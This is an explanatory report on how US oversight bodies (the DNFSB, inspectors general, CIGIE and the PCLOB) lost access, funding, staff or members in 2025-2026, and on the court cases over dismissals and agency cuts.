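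This arrangement held at first, and on July 1, 2025, DNFSB (2025) told Congress that it had no denials of access to report for the previous six months. In its next report, a letter of January 6, 2026, DNFSB (2026) said that the Secretary had not formally denied anything, but it raised concerns about five matters on which the department was late or silent. These included three overdue safety standards and a briefing, due in August 2025, on how staff cuts and reorganization would affect safety oversight.

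The most troubling item concerned an underground laboratory in Nevada where scientists test plutonium without setting off a nuclear explosion. NNSA's leaders were considering an exemption from fire protection rules, although the agency's own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The board's staff tried for five months to discuss it, but NNSA did not engage with them, and in the meantime its leaders conditionally approved the exemption. This is the board's account, and the department may see it differently. If it is accurate, it counts against Sullivan's view, because NNSA's leaders went against their own experts' conclusion and Congress learned of it from the board. However, the board did not change the decision either.

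The department gives a quite different account. In its May 2026 report to Congress, it says that in fiscal 2025 it answered 181 requests for information, handed over more than 3,000 documents, took part in 12 meetings or briefings and completed responses to 13 reporting requirements. It attributes the late standards to the pause for executive orders. These figures may well be right, but they cover the year that ended on September 30, 2025, before Summers left and before most of the trouble began, so they do not address the board's later complaints.

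In its July 10 report, DNFSB (2026) called the access problems the most significant in its history and listed eight requests that the department had explicitly denied since January. Some of the denials ended access that the board's staff had had for years. NNSA stopped letting them listen to a regular safety call with its sites, saying the call was only for its own personnel and contractors. It also shut them out of infrastructure planning meetings that they had attended for a decade. It refused to provide the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex because it intended those documents "strictly for internal purposes."

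Several refusals relied on a memorandum that senior department officials signed on March 10, 2026. According to the board, the officials claimed in it that the Secretary may deny access when the department decides that the board lacks jurisdiction, a claim similar to one in the 2018 order. The day after the signing, NNSA paused its support for a review of the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear weapons at Pantex. A faulty tester could send stray electricity into an explosive device. The board's staff had asked for 33 documents, but NNSA said it first had to work out whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction, and the board has been unable to carry it out. The memorandum cannot explain all of the lost access, because NNSA had already cut off the safety call and some reports from Nevada in January.

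The department's argument has some merit, because the law does limit the board's jurisdiction. It excludes naval reactors, the transport of nuclear explosives and any facility that does no defense nuclear work. Many buildings at the Nevada site are not defense nuclear facilities, and NNSA now blacks out the parts about them in the Nevada reports it sends the board's staff. The board replies that the redactions hide information it needs to judge the safety of the nuclear facilities. A power failure in an ordinary building could seriously affect the plutonium laboratory next door, and the staff could not tell from a redacted report. The statute favors the board on the central point, because it lets the board judge what information it needs.

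But the board cannot enforce that reading by itself. On March 18 its general counsel's office raised its legal objections with the department's lawyers and asked for a meeting. Six weeks later it had no answer. The Secretary did not respond to the April letter by the May 30 deadline. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* reported in July that he had not answered the report to Congress either. In September 2025 department officials had told GAO that the state of the board's membership did not affect their daily dealings with it.

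Meanwhile the department was rewriting its rules. In March the board asked to see draft changes to the safety standards the department follows, and the department missed the April deadline. On August 13 it announced that it had revised 46 operating directives and canceled four more. It is unclear how many of these were on the board's list. A November 20 letter posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asks the department's acting inspector general to find out who was consulted and whether anyone had assessed the effect on safety.

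In July the board also stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports, the monthly reports from the other sites and other technical documents while it worked with the department on how to review them for sensitive information. The inspectors are still working, but people who live near Los Alamos or Pantex can no longer read what they find. In late November Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reported that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site, including its operational databases and schedules of highly hazardous work.

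## What protects inspectors general, and what did the 2025 dismissals show?

An inspector general's office is harder to paralyze than a board. It has no quorum to lose, and when the IG leaves, a deputy normally takes over the same staff and open cases. The IG's own job is much less secure. The president may dismiss an IG for any reason, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed explanation. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 IGs without giving either. A federal judge later found it obvious that he had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the IGs who sued.

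### How the notice rule developed

Congress built up the rule in response to dismissals its members disliked. On the day he took office in 1981, President Reagan removed all 15 confirmed and acting IGs. Members of both parties objected. The complaints died down after Reagan renominated five of those he had removed, but Representative L. H. Fountain, who chaired a House subcommittee on the subject, thought the episode had done serious damage by making IGs look like political appointees, who expect to leave when a new president arrives. The Congressional Research Service notes that IGs then kept their posts through every change of president until 2025.

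Congress added the 30-day period in 2008, but presidents could satisfy the rule with a sentence or two of explanation. In the spring of 2020, Trump notified Congress that he was removing Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's IG, and Steve Linick, the State Department's IG. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act*, he said each time that he no longer had confidence in the official. A bipartisan group of senators replied that a loss of confidence, without further explanation, was not enough.

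Trump also replaced two acting IGs that spring. At the Transportation Department he chose Howard Elliott, who also ran the department's pipeline and hazardous materials agency and so oversaw audits of his own agency.

The amendments of December 2022, set out in full in the notes to the U.S. Code, dealt with each of these moves. Besides giving detailed reasons, the president must now name anyone who has investigated the IG in connection with the removal and report any findings. Congress also restricted forced leave, because a president could otherwise send the removal notice and bar the IG from the office the same day. He must now give 15 days' notice before putting an IG on leave, and he may not do so during the 30 days before a removal unless he determines that the IG's presence is a threat, for example to other employees.

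The amendments also limit who can serve as acting IG. The job goes to the IG's "first assistant," usually the principal deputy, unless the president chooses someone else. That person must be a senior employee who has worked in an IG's office for at least 90 days of the past year, and the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. Elliott would probably not have qualified. The acting IG must report to Congress within 15 days on the work that was under way when the IG left.

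President Biden was the first to use the new removal rule. In March 2024 he notified Congress that he would remove Martin Dickman, the IG of the Railroad Retirement Board, and described a misconduct investigation into him. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had long defended IGs, still considered the explanation inadequate. The rule led to a more informative notice than earlier ones, but no one could force the president to add to it.

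Congress has not given these officials for-cause protection. The Postal Service's IG has it, and can be removed only by the postal governors, for cause and with the agreement of seven of the nine. The Congressional Research Service describes for-cause protection as the most frequently discussed way to strengthen the other IGs, sometimes together with term limits. Whether Congress could now extend it to presidential appointees depends on the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision on presidential removal.

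### The dismissals of January 2025

The emails came from the Office of Presidential Personnel, the White House office that had asked three PCLOB members to resign earlier that week. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, a summary of the lawsuit that followed, says the emails were two sentences long and gave "changing priorities" as the reason. The agencies then cut off the IGs' access to devices, network accounts and buildings.

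Several of the dismissed IGs had overseen national security work, including those at the departments of Defense, State and Energy (Washington Times, 2025). The Energy Department's IG oversees the agency that builds nuclear weapons. The department lost its confirmed IG in the same month that the DNFSB, its outside watchdog, lost its quorum. The IGs at Homeland Security and at Justice, whose work covers the FBI, kept their posts.

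Hannibal "Mike" Ware, the IG of the Small Business Administration, was one of the 17 dismissed IGs and chaired the council that represents all IGs. The same day, he told the White House in a letter that the council did not believe the emails were legally sufficient to dismiss Senate-confirmed IGs. Grassley and Dick Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the president for the missing notice and reasons. CBS News reported that the president still had not replied when the judge ruled eight months later.

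By then the president had nominated IGs for five of the eight agencies in the lawsuit, and the Senate had confirmed one, Cheryl Mason at Veterans Affairs. Democrats objected that she had been a senior adviser to Doug Collins, the secretary whose department she would now audit. The Senate had also confirmed Peter Thomson as IG of the CIA, which was not part of the lawsuit.

Acting officials ran most of the other offices, and the president replaced some of them too. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* counted three acting IGs he had replaced by September 2025. One was René Rocque at the Education Department, who had written to Congress that officials were stonewalling an inquiry into the effects of staff cuts there. The law allows such a replacement if the new acting IG comes from an IG's office and Congress receives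 the required notice. It is not clear that the president replaced Rocque because of the letter, but any acting IG considering a similar one will know what happened. The Energy Department still had an acting IG in November 2026, when the Senate letter about the department's safety rules arrived.

### Why the judge refused reinstatement

Eight of the 17 dismissed inspectors general sued on February 12, 2025. The case is named for Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general. The others came from State, Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services, Agriculture, Education, Labor and the Small Business Administration. They argued that the dismissals had no legal effect because the president had given neither the required notice nor the required reasons. They asked for reinstatement and back pay.

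The government's narrower argument, as summarized in Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al*, was that the law does not make the president wait 30 days after notifying Congress before he dismisses an IG. That could at best have excused his failure to wait, and he had not notified Congress at all. The broader argument was that if the law did limit the president in this way, it unconstitutionally intruded on his power over the executive branch.

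Judge Ana Reyes, a Biden appointee, turned down the IGs' first request for emergency relief within hours. In March she asked both sides why reinstatement would serve the public if the plaintiffs might get only 30 more days and spend them on administrative leave. The 2022 amendments should have made such leave unlikely, because they bar it during those 30 days unless the president finds that the IG is a threat. At the March 27 hearing, Reyes said she was uncomfortable letting the president break the law without consequence.

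Reyes ruled on September 24, 2025, that the president had violated the act, writing that "that much is obvious." But an injunction, a court order reinstating the IGs, required proof of irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money could not make good. Reyes did not think that losing 30 days of work met that test. The president could also have sent Congress the notice and lawfully removed any reinstated IGs a month later. She called the missing notice a violation of a statute and not "a structural breach," the kind of extraordinary situation in which a judge might reinstate an official.

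Reyes's finding that the president broke the law is narrow because she assumed, without deciding, that the notice rule was constitutional. Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* quotes her describing the precedents that limit presidential removal as "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice." The Supreme Court had just agreed to review the dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, so Reyes paused the rest of the case, including the claim for back pay, until the Court ruled.

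The judge's reasoning on reinstatement is hard to fault if the 30-day notice rule exists to benefit the IG, but Congress wrote the rule largely for itself, so that its members could object in time. Reinstatement would have required the president to give specific reasons for each dismissal or leave the IG in place. Congress, which had not received that information, was not a party to the suit, although Senator Chuck Schumer and 28 other Democratic senators filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs. The dismissed IGs could sue, but in the judge's view they had lost only a month of work, which was too little to justify reinstating them.

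Oddly, LeBlanc and Felten won their PCLOB lawsuit in the trial court even though their statute had no removal clause. Judge Walton inferred that Congress had limited the president's grounds for dismissing them. The IGs had an explicit clause, but it limited only the procedure, and a court that enforces a procedure can often do no more than make the president start again. Mark Greenblatt, the dismissed Interior Department IG, who had not joined the IGs' suit, said it mattered that the court had acknowledged the violation.

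The case started moving again after the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* in June 2026. The two sides filed a joint report on July 13. A week later Reyes told them to submit requests by August 3 for a conference on their motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial. She told them to schedule the conference for the week of August 24. She seems not to have ruled on back pay since.

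If the plaintiffs win money, it may not be much. The government could argue that each lost about a month's salary, because the president needed only to wait 30 days to dismiss them. Maurene Comey, a dismissed federal prosecutor, did better in October 2026. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reported that a judge in New York ordered back pay from her dismissal in July 2025 until she accepted another job that December. But she had civil service protection against dismissal without cause, which an IG does not have.

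### When a secretary can halt an inquiry

An IG's inquiry can be stopped without dismissing the IG. The U.S. Code generally forbids an agency's head or deputy head to prevent an IG from starting or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena, but Congress made exceptions for several departments that handle secrets. The Defense Department's exception is the most important.

Under the U.S. Code, the Defense IG works under the "authority, direction, and control" of the Secretary whenever an inquiry needs information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, the department's own criminal investigations related to national security, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The last category is broad enough to cover nearly any classified program a Secretary wants to protect. The Secretary may stop the IG from beginning,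 continuing or finishing such an inquiry if he determines that this is necessary to preserve national security interests.

When the Secretary uses the exemption, the IG must send a statement within 30 days to the armed services committees and the committees that handle government oversight. The Secretary then has another 30 days to send them his reasons, so a Secretary who wanted to bury an inquiry would have to tell the committees that it existed. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info* points out that nobody below the Secretary can use the exemption, so a general or a program manager can't rely on it to withhold records.

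The CIA's director has a similar power under 50 U.S.C. § 3517. He may stop his IG's inquiry to protect vital national security interests, but he must send the intelligence committees a classified explanation within seven days, and the IG can send them comments. At Homeland Security, according to a 2011 text of the U.S. Code, the Secretary can step in only after the IG has decided to open an inquiry or issue a subpoena.

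These notices go to committees and may be classified, so the public might never learn of a particular use. One known use was at the Justice Department, where the Attorney General has a comparable power. In late 1997, the department's IG finished a report on how federal investigators had handled allegations that drug traffickers linked to the Contras, a Nicaraguan rebel army, had sold crack cocaine in California. Attorney General Janet Reno blocked its release in January 1998 because of law enforcement concerns. She withdrew her objection that July, and the IG published the report. In this case, the power delayed publication by about half a year but did not stop the inquiry.

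More recently, a Secretary left the power unused despite an obvious motive to try it. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent details of an upcoming strike in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app, to a group that accidentally included a journalist. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Defense IG's office to look into it. The inquiry required access to operational plans, the first category in the statute, so Hegseth could arguably have tried to stop it. He declined an interview and sent a written statement, but the evaluation went ahead. In December 2025 Steven Stebbins, who had run the office since Storch's dismissal, reported that Hegseth had broken department policy by sending nonpublic operational information from his personal phone, and that this had created a risk to the operation.

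Hegseth probably let the inquiry into his own conduct continue partly because the committee leaders had requested it. If he had halted it, he would have had to explain himself to the same senators within weeks. An inquiry that nobody in Congress had requested would have had less protection.

### What an IG can change, and what can be kept from Congress

An IG who gets the records can change a secret program without the power to give orders. In 2006 Congress told the Justice Department's IG to review the FBI's use of national security letters, which demand customer records from businesses without a judge's approval. His staff also found "exigent letters" in the FBI's files, and his office reported in March 2007 that FBI counterterrorism staff had sent more than 700 of them to phone companies. These letters claimed an emergency and promised that a subpoena would follow. Often there was no emergency,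 and nobody had asked for the subpoena. The FBI banned exigent letters that month and later built a computer system to track its national security letters.

The same offices receive complaints from employees of secret programs, who cannot lawfully take those complaints to the press. Under federal law, an employee of the National Security Agency, for example, can report an "urgent concern" to the Defense IG. The IG then has a short time to judge whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the agency's head must send it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. A similar law covers the IG for the intelligence agencies as a group.

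In August 2019 an intelligence officer used that route to complain that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Atkinson, then the IG, found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence. Maguire did not forward it within the seven days. Justice Department lawyers had advised him that it was not legally an "urgent concern" because it concerned the president's conduct, not an intelligence activity under Maguire's authority.

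Atkinson disagreed, and on September 9 he told the intelligence committees that the complaint existed, but not what was in it. This led the House committee to issue a subpoena, and the administration released the complaint before the end of the month. The House impeached the president in December. The following April, Trump gave the statutory notice that he was dismissing Atkinson and put him on leave immediately.

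The Justice Department's reading of the law was arguable, since the definition of an urgent concern refers to intelligence activities. But the officials who applied it worked for the president, who was the subject of the complaint. The complaint reached Congress because Atkinson could write to the committees without Maguire's permission. If he had not written to them, the committees might not have known what to ask for.

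### The case for the dismissals and the case against

The administration's defense rested mainly on the Constitution. IGs work inside the executive branch, for which the president is responsible, and even the plaintiffs did not dispute that he could remove them. Soskin (2025), a former Transportation Department IG, made the argument for the government's side in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*. He called removal at will "the overwhelming default rule" and said the narrow exceptions to it did not cover IGs. A new president also has a practical reason to want his own IGs, since they have subpoena power and can take up much of a department's time. Reagan's removals, which Congress eventually accepted, are the closest precedent.

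This defense is weakest on the notice requirement. The rule let Trump dismiss all 17 inspectors general as long as he wrote to Congress 30 days beforehand. The government treated even that as a limit on his power, because he would have had to keep officials he did not trust for those 30 days. That is a real but small constraint, and it does not explain why he never sent Congress his reasons, even after Senators Grassley and Durbin asked for them.

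The White House told the press that the dismissed IGs were "rogue, partisan bureaucrats who have weaponized the justice system against their political enemies." If the president had evidence of that against particular IGs, it belonged in the notice. He had appointed some of the 17 himself in his first term, including Greenblatt. In her opinion, Reyes praised each plaintiff's record and wrote that they "deserved better from their government."

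Critics worried most about the IGs still in office. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a left-leaning research group, argued that fear of retribution may be keeping them quiet. Its example was a single whistleblower's allegation that the Social Security Administration's acting IG had an informal policy of not contradicting or criticizing the Department of Government Efficiency, the White House's cost-cutting team. Later in 2025, the White House budget office withheld money from the IGs' joint council, which strengthened the suspicion that the dismissals were part of a wider campaign.

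Stebbins's report on Hegseth counts against the most pessimistic version of this argument, because an acting IG with no job security published findings that embarrassed the Secretary he worked under. But senators from both parties had asked for that inquiry, and millions of people already knew about the messages. Most IG work in a secret department starts with a tip or an auditor's hunch that outsiders don't know about, so if an acting IG decides not to pursue one, Congress will probably never find out.

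## How can a watchdog be starved of money and staff?

An inspector general (IG) needs auditors to follow up on tips, and many offices have fewer of them than they used to. Newhouse (2026), in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*, reported that the average IG office in a cabinet department had shrunk by 19 percent since the end of 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce. A watchdog can lose money or staff at several points between the president's budget and its own payroll, and different officials control each one.

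### From the budget request to the payroll

A watchdog tells the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) what it needs, and OMB decides what the president will ask Congress for. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the White House proposed cutting the Homeland Security inspector general's office by 85 full-time employees and nearly $22 million. According to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*, the White House acknowledged in its budget documents that the staff cuts would affect the office's capacity to oversee the department.

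Congress then appropriates the money, and it does not have to follow the request. The White House asked for $45 million for the DNFSB for fiscal 2026, but ExchangeMonitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026) reports that Congress provided $42 million. The White House asked for $45 million again for fiscal 2027, but the House Appropriations Committee advanced a bill with $42 million, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB would again receive $42 million under House Apps bill* (2026). The administration requested the higher amounts even though it left four of the board's seats empty.

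OMB must then apportion the money, which means releasing it to the agency. This step is supposed to stop agencies from running out of money before the year ends. Lieberman (2026) found in *White House Blocks $2 Billion for Education* that under earlier presidents, OMB nearly always finished within a month and a half of the budget becoming law. In 2026 it took more than four months to release the full amounts for 31 Education Department programs. By September 1 it had released only $323 million of the $790 million that Congress had approved for the department's research institute. If OMB waits until an appropriation expires, the unspent money goes back to the Treasury, so a long delay can cut an agency's funding without a vote in Congress.

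The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 is meant to stop presidents from withholding money that Congress has approved. It lets them delay spending for a few reasons, such as unforeseen events, but not because they disagree with a program. To cancel the money, they have to ask Congress.

The agency's own leaders control the last step, when they fill jobs, sign leases or lay people off, but some costs at this stage are outside their control. The DNFSB's office lease was due to expire in March 2026, and the government's property agency had estimated that relocating would cost $25.8 million, or 61 percent of the board's appropriation for the year. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) says the two agencies were looking for a way to reduce the space and cost but did not yet know the final cost.

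### What each watchdog has to work with

The DNFSB employed the equivalent of 112 full-time staff in fiscal 2025, and the law caps it at 130. Congress gave the PCLOB $13.7 million for fiscal 2024, its last full budget before the dismissals. That paid for a few dozen employees at most. The Homeland Security IG has several hundred employees and had a budget of roughly $220 million a year before the proposed cut.

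The table compares these budgets with the spending each body oversees. The nuclear weapons figure comes from the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), and the intelligence figure from ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The Homeland Security figure is the $118.4 billion proposed for fiscal 2027 divided by 1.057, because FedScoop reports that the proposal was 5.7 percent above the 2026 level.

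| Watchdog | Budget | Spending it oversees | Arithmetic, in millions | Dollars overseen per watchdog dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNFSB, fiscal 2026 | $42 million | NNSA, $25.40 billion | 25,400 ÷ 42 | About 605 |
| PCLOB, fiscal 2024 | $13.7 million | National Intelligence Program, $76.5 billion | 76,500 ÷ 13.7 | About 5,580 |
| Homeland Security IG, fiscal 2026 | About $220 million | The department, about $112 billion | 112,000 ÷ 220 | About 510 |

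These ratios are crude. The PCLOB's looks worse than it should because much of the intelligence budget pays for things other than counterterrorism. The DNFSB also oversees the cleanup of old weapons sites, so its ratio looks better than it should. The Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* lists a request of $8.18 billion for the department's whole cleanup program in fiscal 2027. Money is also a poor measure of the work, since reading the safety analysis for a $5 billion building may take no longer than reading the one for a $500 million building. The number of engineers is probably a more useful measure for the DNFSB, which wants about 80 technical employees in fiscal 2027 to cover roughly 100 facilities.

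The trend is more worrying than the ratio in any one year. NNSA asked for $32.80 billion for fiscal 2027, an increase of 29 percent. If Congress agrees and keeps the DNFSB at $42 million, NNSA will have about $781 for every dollar the board has (32,800 ÷ 42). The board would need about $54 million to keep the 2026 ratio, so it could fall behind even without a budget cut.

### The council that lost its funding

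In autumn 2025 OMB used apportionment against the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), a watchdog body that Congress created in 2008. CIGIE trains IGs' staff, sets standards for their work and investigates complaints about IGs. It also runs Oversight.gov, where the public can read IG reports. Much of its money comes from contributions by the IGs' offices.

OMB declined to apportion CIGIE's money for the fiscal year that began on October 1. Two days before the year began, two senior Republican senators, Collins and Grassley (2025), wrote to OMB's director, Russell Vought, to ask why OMB had made this "policy decision." An OMB spokesperson told reporters that IGs had become "corrupt" and "partisan" and that some had "lied to the public," according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council*. OMB did not claim that CIGIE was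 short of work or had wasted its funds, so the withholding looks very much like the kind of policy dispute the 1974 act was meant to keep out of the apportionment process.

The websites of CIGIE and dozens of IGs went offline on the day the government shut down. The shutdown could have explained this, but the notices on the sites cited a "lack of apportionment of funds." FEDmanager's *White House Moves to Defund Key Oversight Office; Websites Go Dark* reported that this wording differed from the notices on other government websites during the shutdown, and that CIGIE's 25 permanent employees faced furlough. Two House Democrats, Garcia and Raskin (2025), put the withheld money at $28 million or more.

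In November, OMB partly relented and released $4,287,000 to keep CIGIE running until January 30, 2026, when the stopgap funding law expired. *After Collins and Grassley Turn Up the Heat, OMB Unlocks $4.3MM* (The Maine Wire, 2025) reported that OMB would also review CIGIE's activities. The release was about 15 percent of the $28 million, but it covered only the first four months of the fiscal year. A full year at the same rate would come to about $13 million, still less than half.

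CIGIE got this money partly because Grassley chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, Collins chaired the Appropriations Committee, and both belonged to the president's party. Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025) described OMB's move as a reversal, which Grassley applauded. The sources do not mention a court order. A small watchdog without allies on those committees would have had a harder time getting its money.

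### A staff cut proposed by the watchdog's own chairman

The most serious threat to the DNFSB's staffing came from inside the agency. In August 2018 its acting chairman, Bruce Hamilton, announced a plan to reduce the staff from about 120 to about 80 while stationing more inspectors at the weapons sites. Inspectors who work at a site see things that engineers in Washington do not, but the plan would have sharply reduced the number of engineers in Washington, who do most of the detailed technical reviews, such as checking whether a building would survive an earthquake.

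Congress stopped the plan through the spending law for fiscal 2019, which barred the board from using its money to reorganize. The agency was still close to its old size in 2025. Hamilton had announced the plan in advance, so legislators knew what to forbid. They would have had a much harder time blocking a chairman who quietly left 40 jobs unfilled over three years.

### When the regulator went home

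The DNFSB kept working through the 43-day shutdown that began on October 1, 2025, but NNSA furloughed about 1,400 of its federal employees and kept fewer than 400 on duty. Patricia Lee wrote in an April 22 letter to the Secretary of Energy that this had not happened before in recent history (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

The contractors who operate the sites continued their nuclear work. NNSA normally monitors them through facility representatives, federal employees who observe daily operations. During a shutdown, an agency may keep "excepted" staff at work, for example to protect human life, and each of NNSA's seven field offices decided for itself which jobs qualified. Six eventually kept facility representatives on for certain duties, but those duties did not necessarily match the work the contractors were doing. Lee wrote that some contractors carried out significant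 work with little day-to-day federal oversight. Her letter does not describe any accident.

The DNFSB treats its resident inspectors as excepted from furlough during a shutdown, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its inspectors at commercial reactors. So for several weeks a board with almost no members provided steadier oversight than the department that regulates the sites. The board could not have replaced NNSA's staff, because its inspectors cannot order a contractor to stop work. Lee could only advise the department to plan better for the next shutdown.

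A watchdog is better protected in a shutdown if it can spend each appropriation for more than a year, because it can pay salaries from what is left of the previous one. The White House's proposed text for fiscal 2027 would let the DNFSB spend that year's money until September 30, 2028.

The administration also used the 2025 shutdown to begin layoffs, sending notices to about 4,200 employees at seven agencies, including Homeland Security, before a judge blocked the layoffs. Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'* reports that in a later settlement OMB agreed to withdraw the guidance that had authorized them.

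### Can the executive disable an agency without repealing its law?

Only Congress can abolish an agency it created by statute. It is less clear whether the executive branch can keep the agency in name while dismissing nearly all its staff. The main test is *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought*, a lawsuit over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis to police lending and other consumer finance.

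In early 2025 Vought, who also served as the CFPB's acting director, halted much of its work and began planning layoffs of up to 90 percent of the staff. The employees' union sued. In March 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued a preliminary injunction barring mass layoffs while the case continued. She thought the union would probably win its claim that the administration could not eliminate the bureau by executive action alone.

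The government argued that staffing is a manager's decision. Congress had not set staff levels for the bureau, and employees who lose their jobs have their own complaints process under civil service law. The union replied that the layoffs and stop-work orders together amounted to closing the bureau, which only Congress may do. Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog for lawyers who advise financial companies, reported that several appeals judges asked the government's lawyer whether its theory had any limit, and what a court could ever review if an agency head could stop all the agency's work indefinitely.

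In August 2025, two judges of a three-judge panel of the appeals court in Washington sided with the government. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Gets Nod to Fire Most CFPB Workers as Court Lifts Hold* explained that they did so partly because they thought the union had not challenged a final agency decision. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and heard argument in February 2026. The next month, the administration proposed a milder plan. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back To District Court* (2026) reports that the plan would keep 556 employees, and that the workforce had already fallen from about 1,723 to about 1,174.

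On June 19 the full court refused to let those cuts begin immediately and sent the case back to Jackson to decide whether the new plan justified changing her order, without answering the main question. Both sides then asked for a pause, which the district court granted on July 10. The National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026) reports that the injunction stays in force while the Senate considers a nominee for director, who could keep or drop the plan. If no director is in place by January 3, 2027, the parties must tell the court whether the pause should continue.

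The bureau survives, but about a third of its employees had left by the time of the March plan, despite an injunction against mass layoffs. An injunction cannot easily stop people from resigning. In May 2026 the bureau announced it would move all its staff to Washington. Cai (2026), in *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog staff*, thought the move would probably drive more of them out. The July pause does not cover the bureau's return-to-office order.

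The union's argument is strongest where a statute lists specific duties. Even then, the government can always say that a smaller staff will perform them, and a judge has to guess how many people the duties require. That would be especially hard for an advisory body such as the PCLOB, because two analysts can review a surveillance program to some extent, though perhaps only one program every few years.

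Clearer statutory language makes it easier for a judge to rule on staff cuts. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress barred the Department of Homeland Security from substantially reducing the functions of its disaster agency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). When department officials told FEMA to plan for a 50 percent staff cut, unions sued, and in September 2026 Judge Susan Illston ruled the plan unlawful. She wrote that the 50 percent figure "appears as if pulled from thin air," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts was unlawful* (2026). FEMA had not carried out the full cut, and she left the two sides to work out a remedy.

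Vought also tried to cut off the CFPB's money. The bureau gets its funds from the Federal Reserve instead of from yearly appropriations, and he declined to request any. Three district courts have rejected the legal theory behind this. The latest, in Oregon, held on September 25 that the refusal broke the law and violated the Constitution's separation of powers, according to The Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026).

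### Starved, or just small?

Critics of the administration often describe watchdogs as starved. That fits CIGIE in October 2025, when OMB withheld money that Congress had approved, citing what inspectors general had reported and how they had behaved. It doesn't fit the budget of the DNFSB, which Congress has kept small for decades through a legal cap on its staff. The DNFSB's budget has stayed level while the weapons program has grown. The PCLOB was also very small long before anyone dismissed its members.

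Inspector general (IG) offices have lost nearly 1,500 employees across the government since 2024, but the administration was shrinking most of the civil service at the same time, so the losses alone do not show that anyone singled them out. The fiscal 2027 budget requests are stronger evidence. The White House wanted to cut the Homeland Security IG while the department grew. It also requested 8.1 percent less for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission but 24.2 percent less for the commission's IG, whose $14.2 million would include $1.3 million for audits of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB).

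A government may have good reason to cut a watchdog that does its job badly. CIGIE comes closest to such a case. Newhouse (2026), in *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*, reported in July that supporters of abolishing it cited a GAO finding that it frequently missed requirements when it investigated allegations against IGs. That is a real failing. But OMB had withheld CIGIE's money months earlier, for a different reason. The bill would also give the White House authority over IGs, according to the advocacy group American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026), and it is hard to see how that would fix slow investigations. The House Oversight Committee advanced the bill in September 2026.

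Congress also had an excuse to shrink the DNFSB in 2018, when the board's members were feuding. The board's own chairman had provided a plan for doing so. Congress instead kept the staff and changed the rules for the members.

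## Can a president dismiss the members of an oversight board?

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the heads of powerful regulatory agencies for any reason, even if a statute forbids it. The Court did not decide whether he may also dismiss the members of a board that can only investigate and advise. Two dismissed members of the PCLOB are testing that question in *LeBlanc v. PCLOB*. They have to show both that Congress limited the president's power to dismiss them and that the Constitution allows such a limit for a board like theirs. Their argument is weak on the first point and better on the second.

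### From a postmaster to a consumer bureau

The Constitution sets out how senior officials are appointed, but the only way it mentions to remove them is impeachment. The Supreme Court has been deciding for a century how else they can be removed.

*Myers v. United States* (1926) concerned Frank Myers, a postmaster in Portland, Oregon. President Wilson fired him without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. Myers sued for back pay and lost. Chief Justice Taft, himself a former president, reasoned that a president carries out the laws through other people and must be able to remove those for whom he can no longer be responsible. This reasoning went well beyond the facts of the case. The 1876 law gave the Senate a veto over dismissals, whereas later laws usually required only that the president have a good reason. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether *Myers* applies to both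 kinds of law.

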